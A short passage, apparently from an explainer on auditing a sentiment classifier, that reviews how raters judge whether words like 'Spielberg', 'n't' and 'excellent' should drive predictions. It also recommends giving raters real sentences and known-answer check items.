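For "Spielberg", the answer to both questions is no, so the classifier should ignore it. For "n't", the answer is yes to the first question and no to the second, so the classifier should use it together with the words around it. For "excellent", the answer to the first question is yes, and most raters also answer yes to the second.

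Raters, human or machine, should see each rule with a few real sentences that contain it. Wang and colleagues found that annotators who saw five sentences containing a word gave the same answer as those who saw all of them for 21 of 25 words. It also helps to include some rules with known answers, such as a planted nonsense phrase and an unmistakable insult, because a rater who gets those wrong has misunderstood the task.
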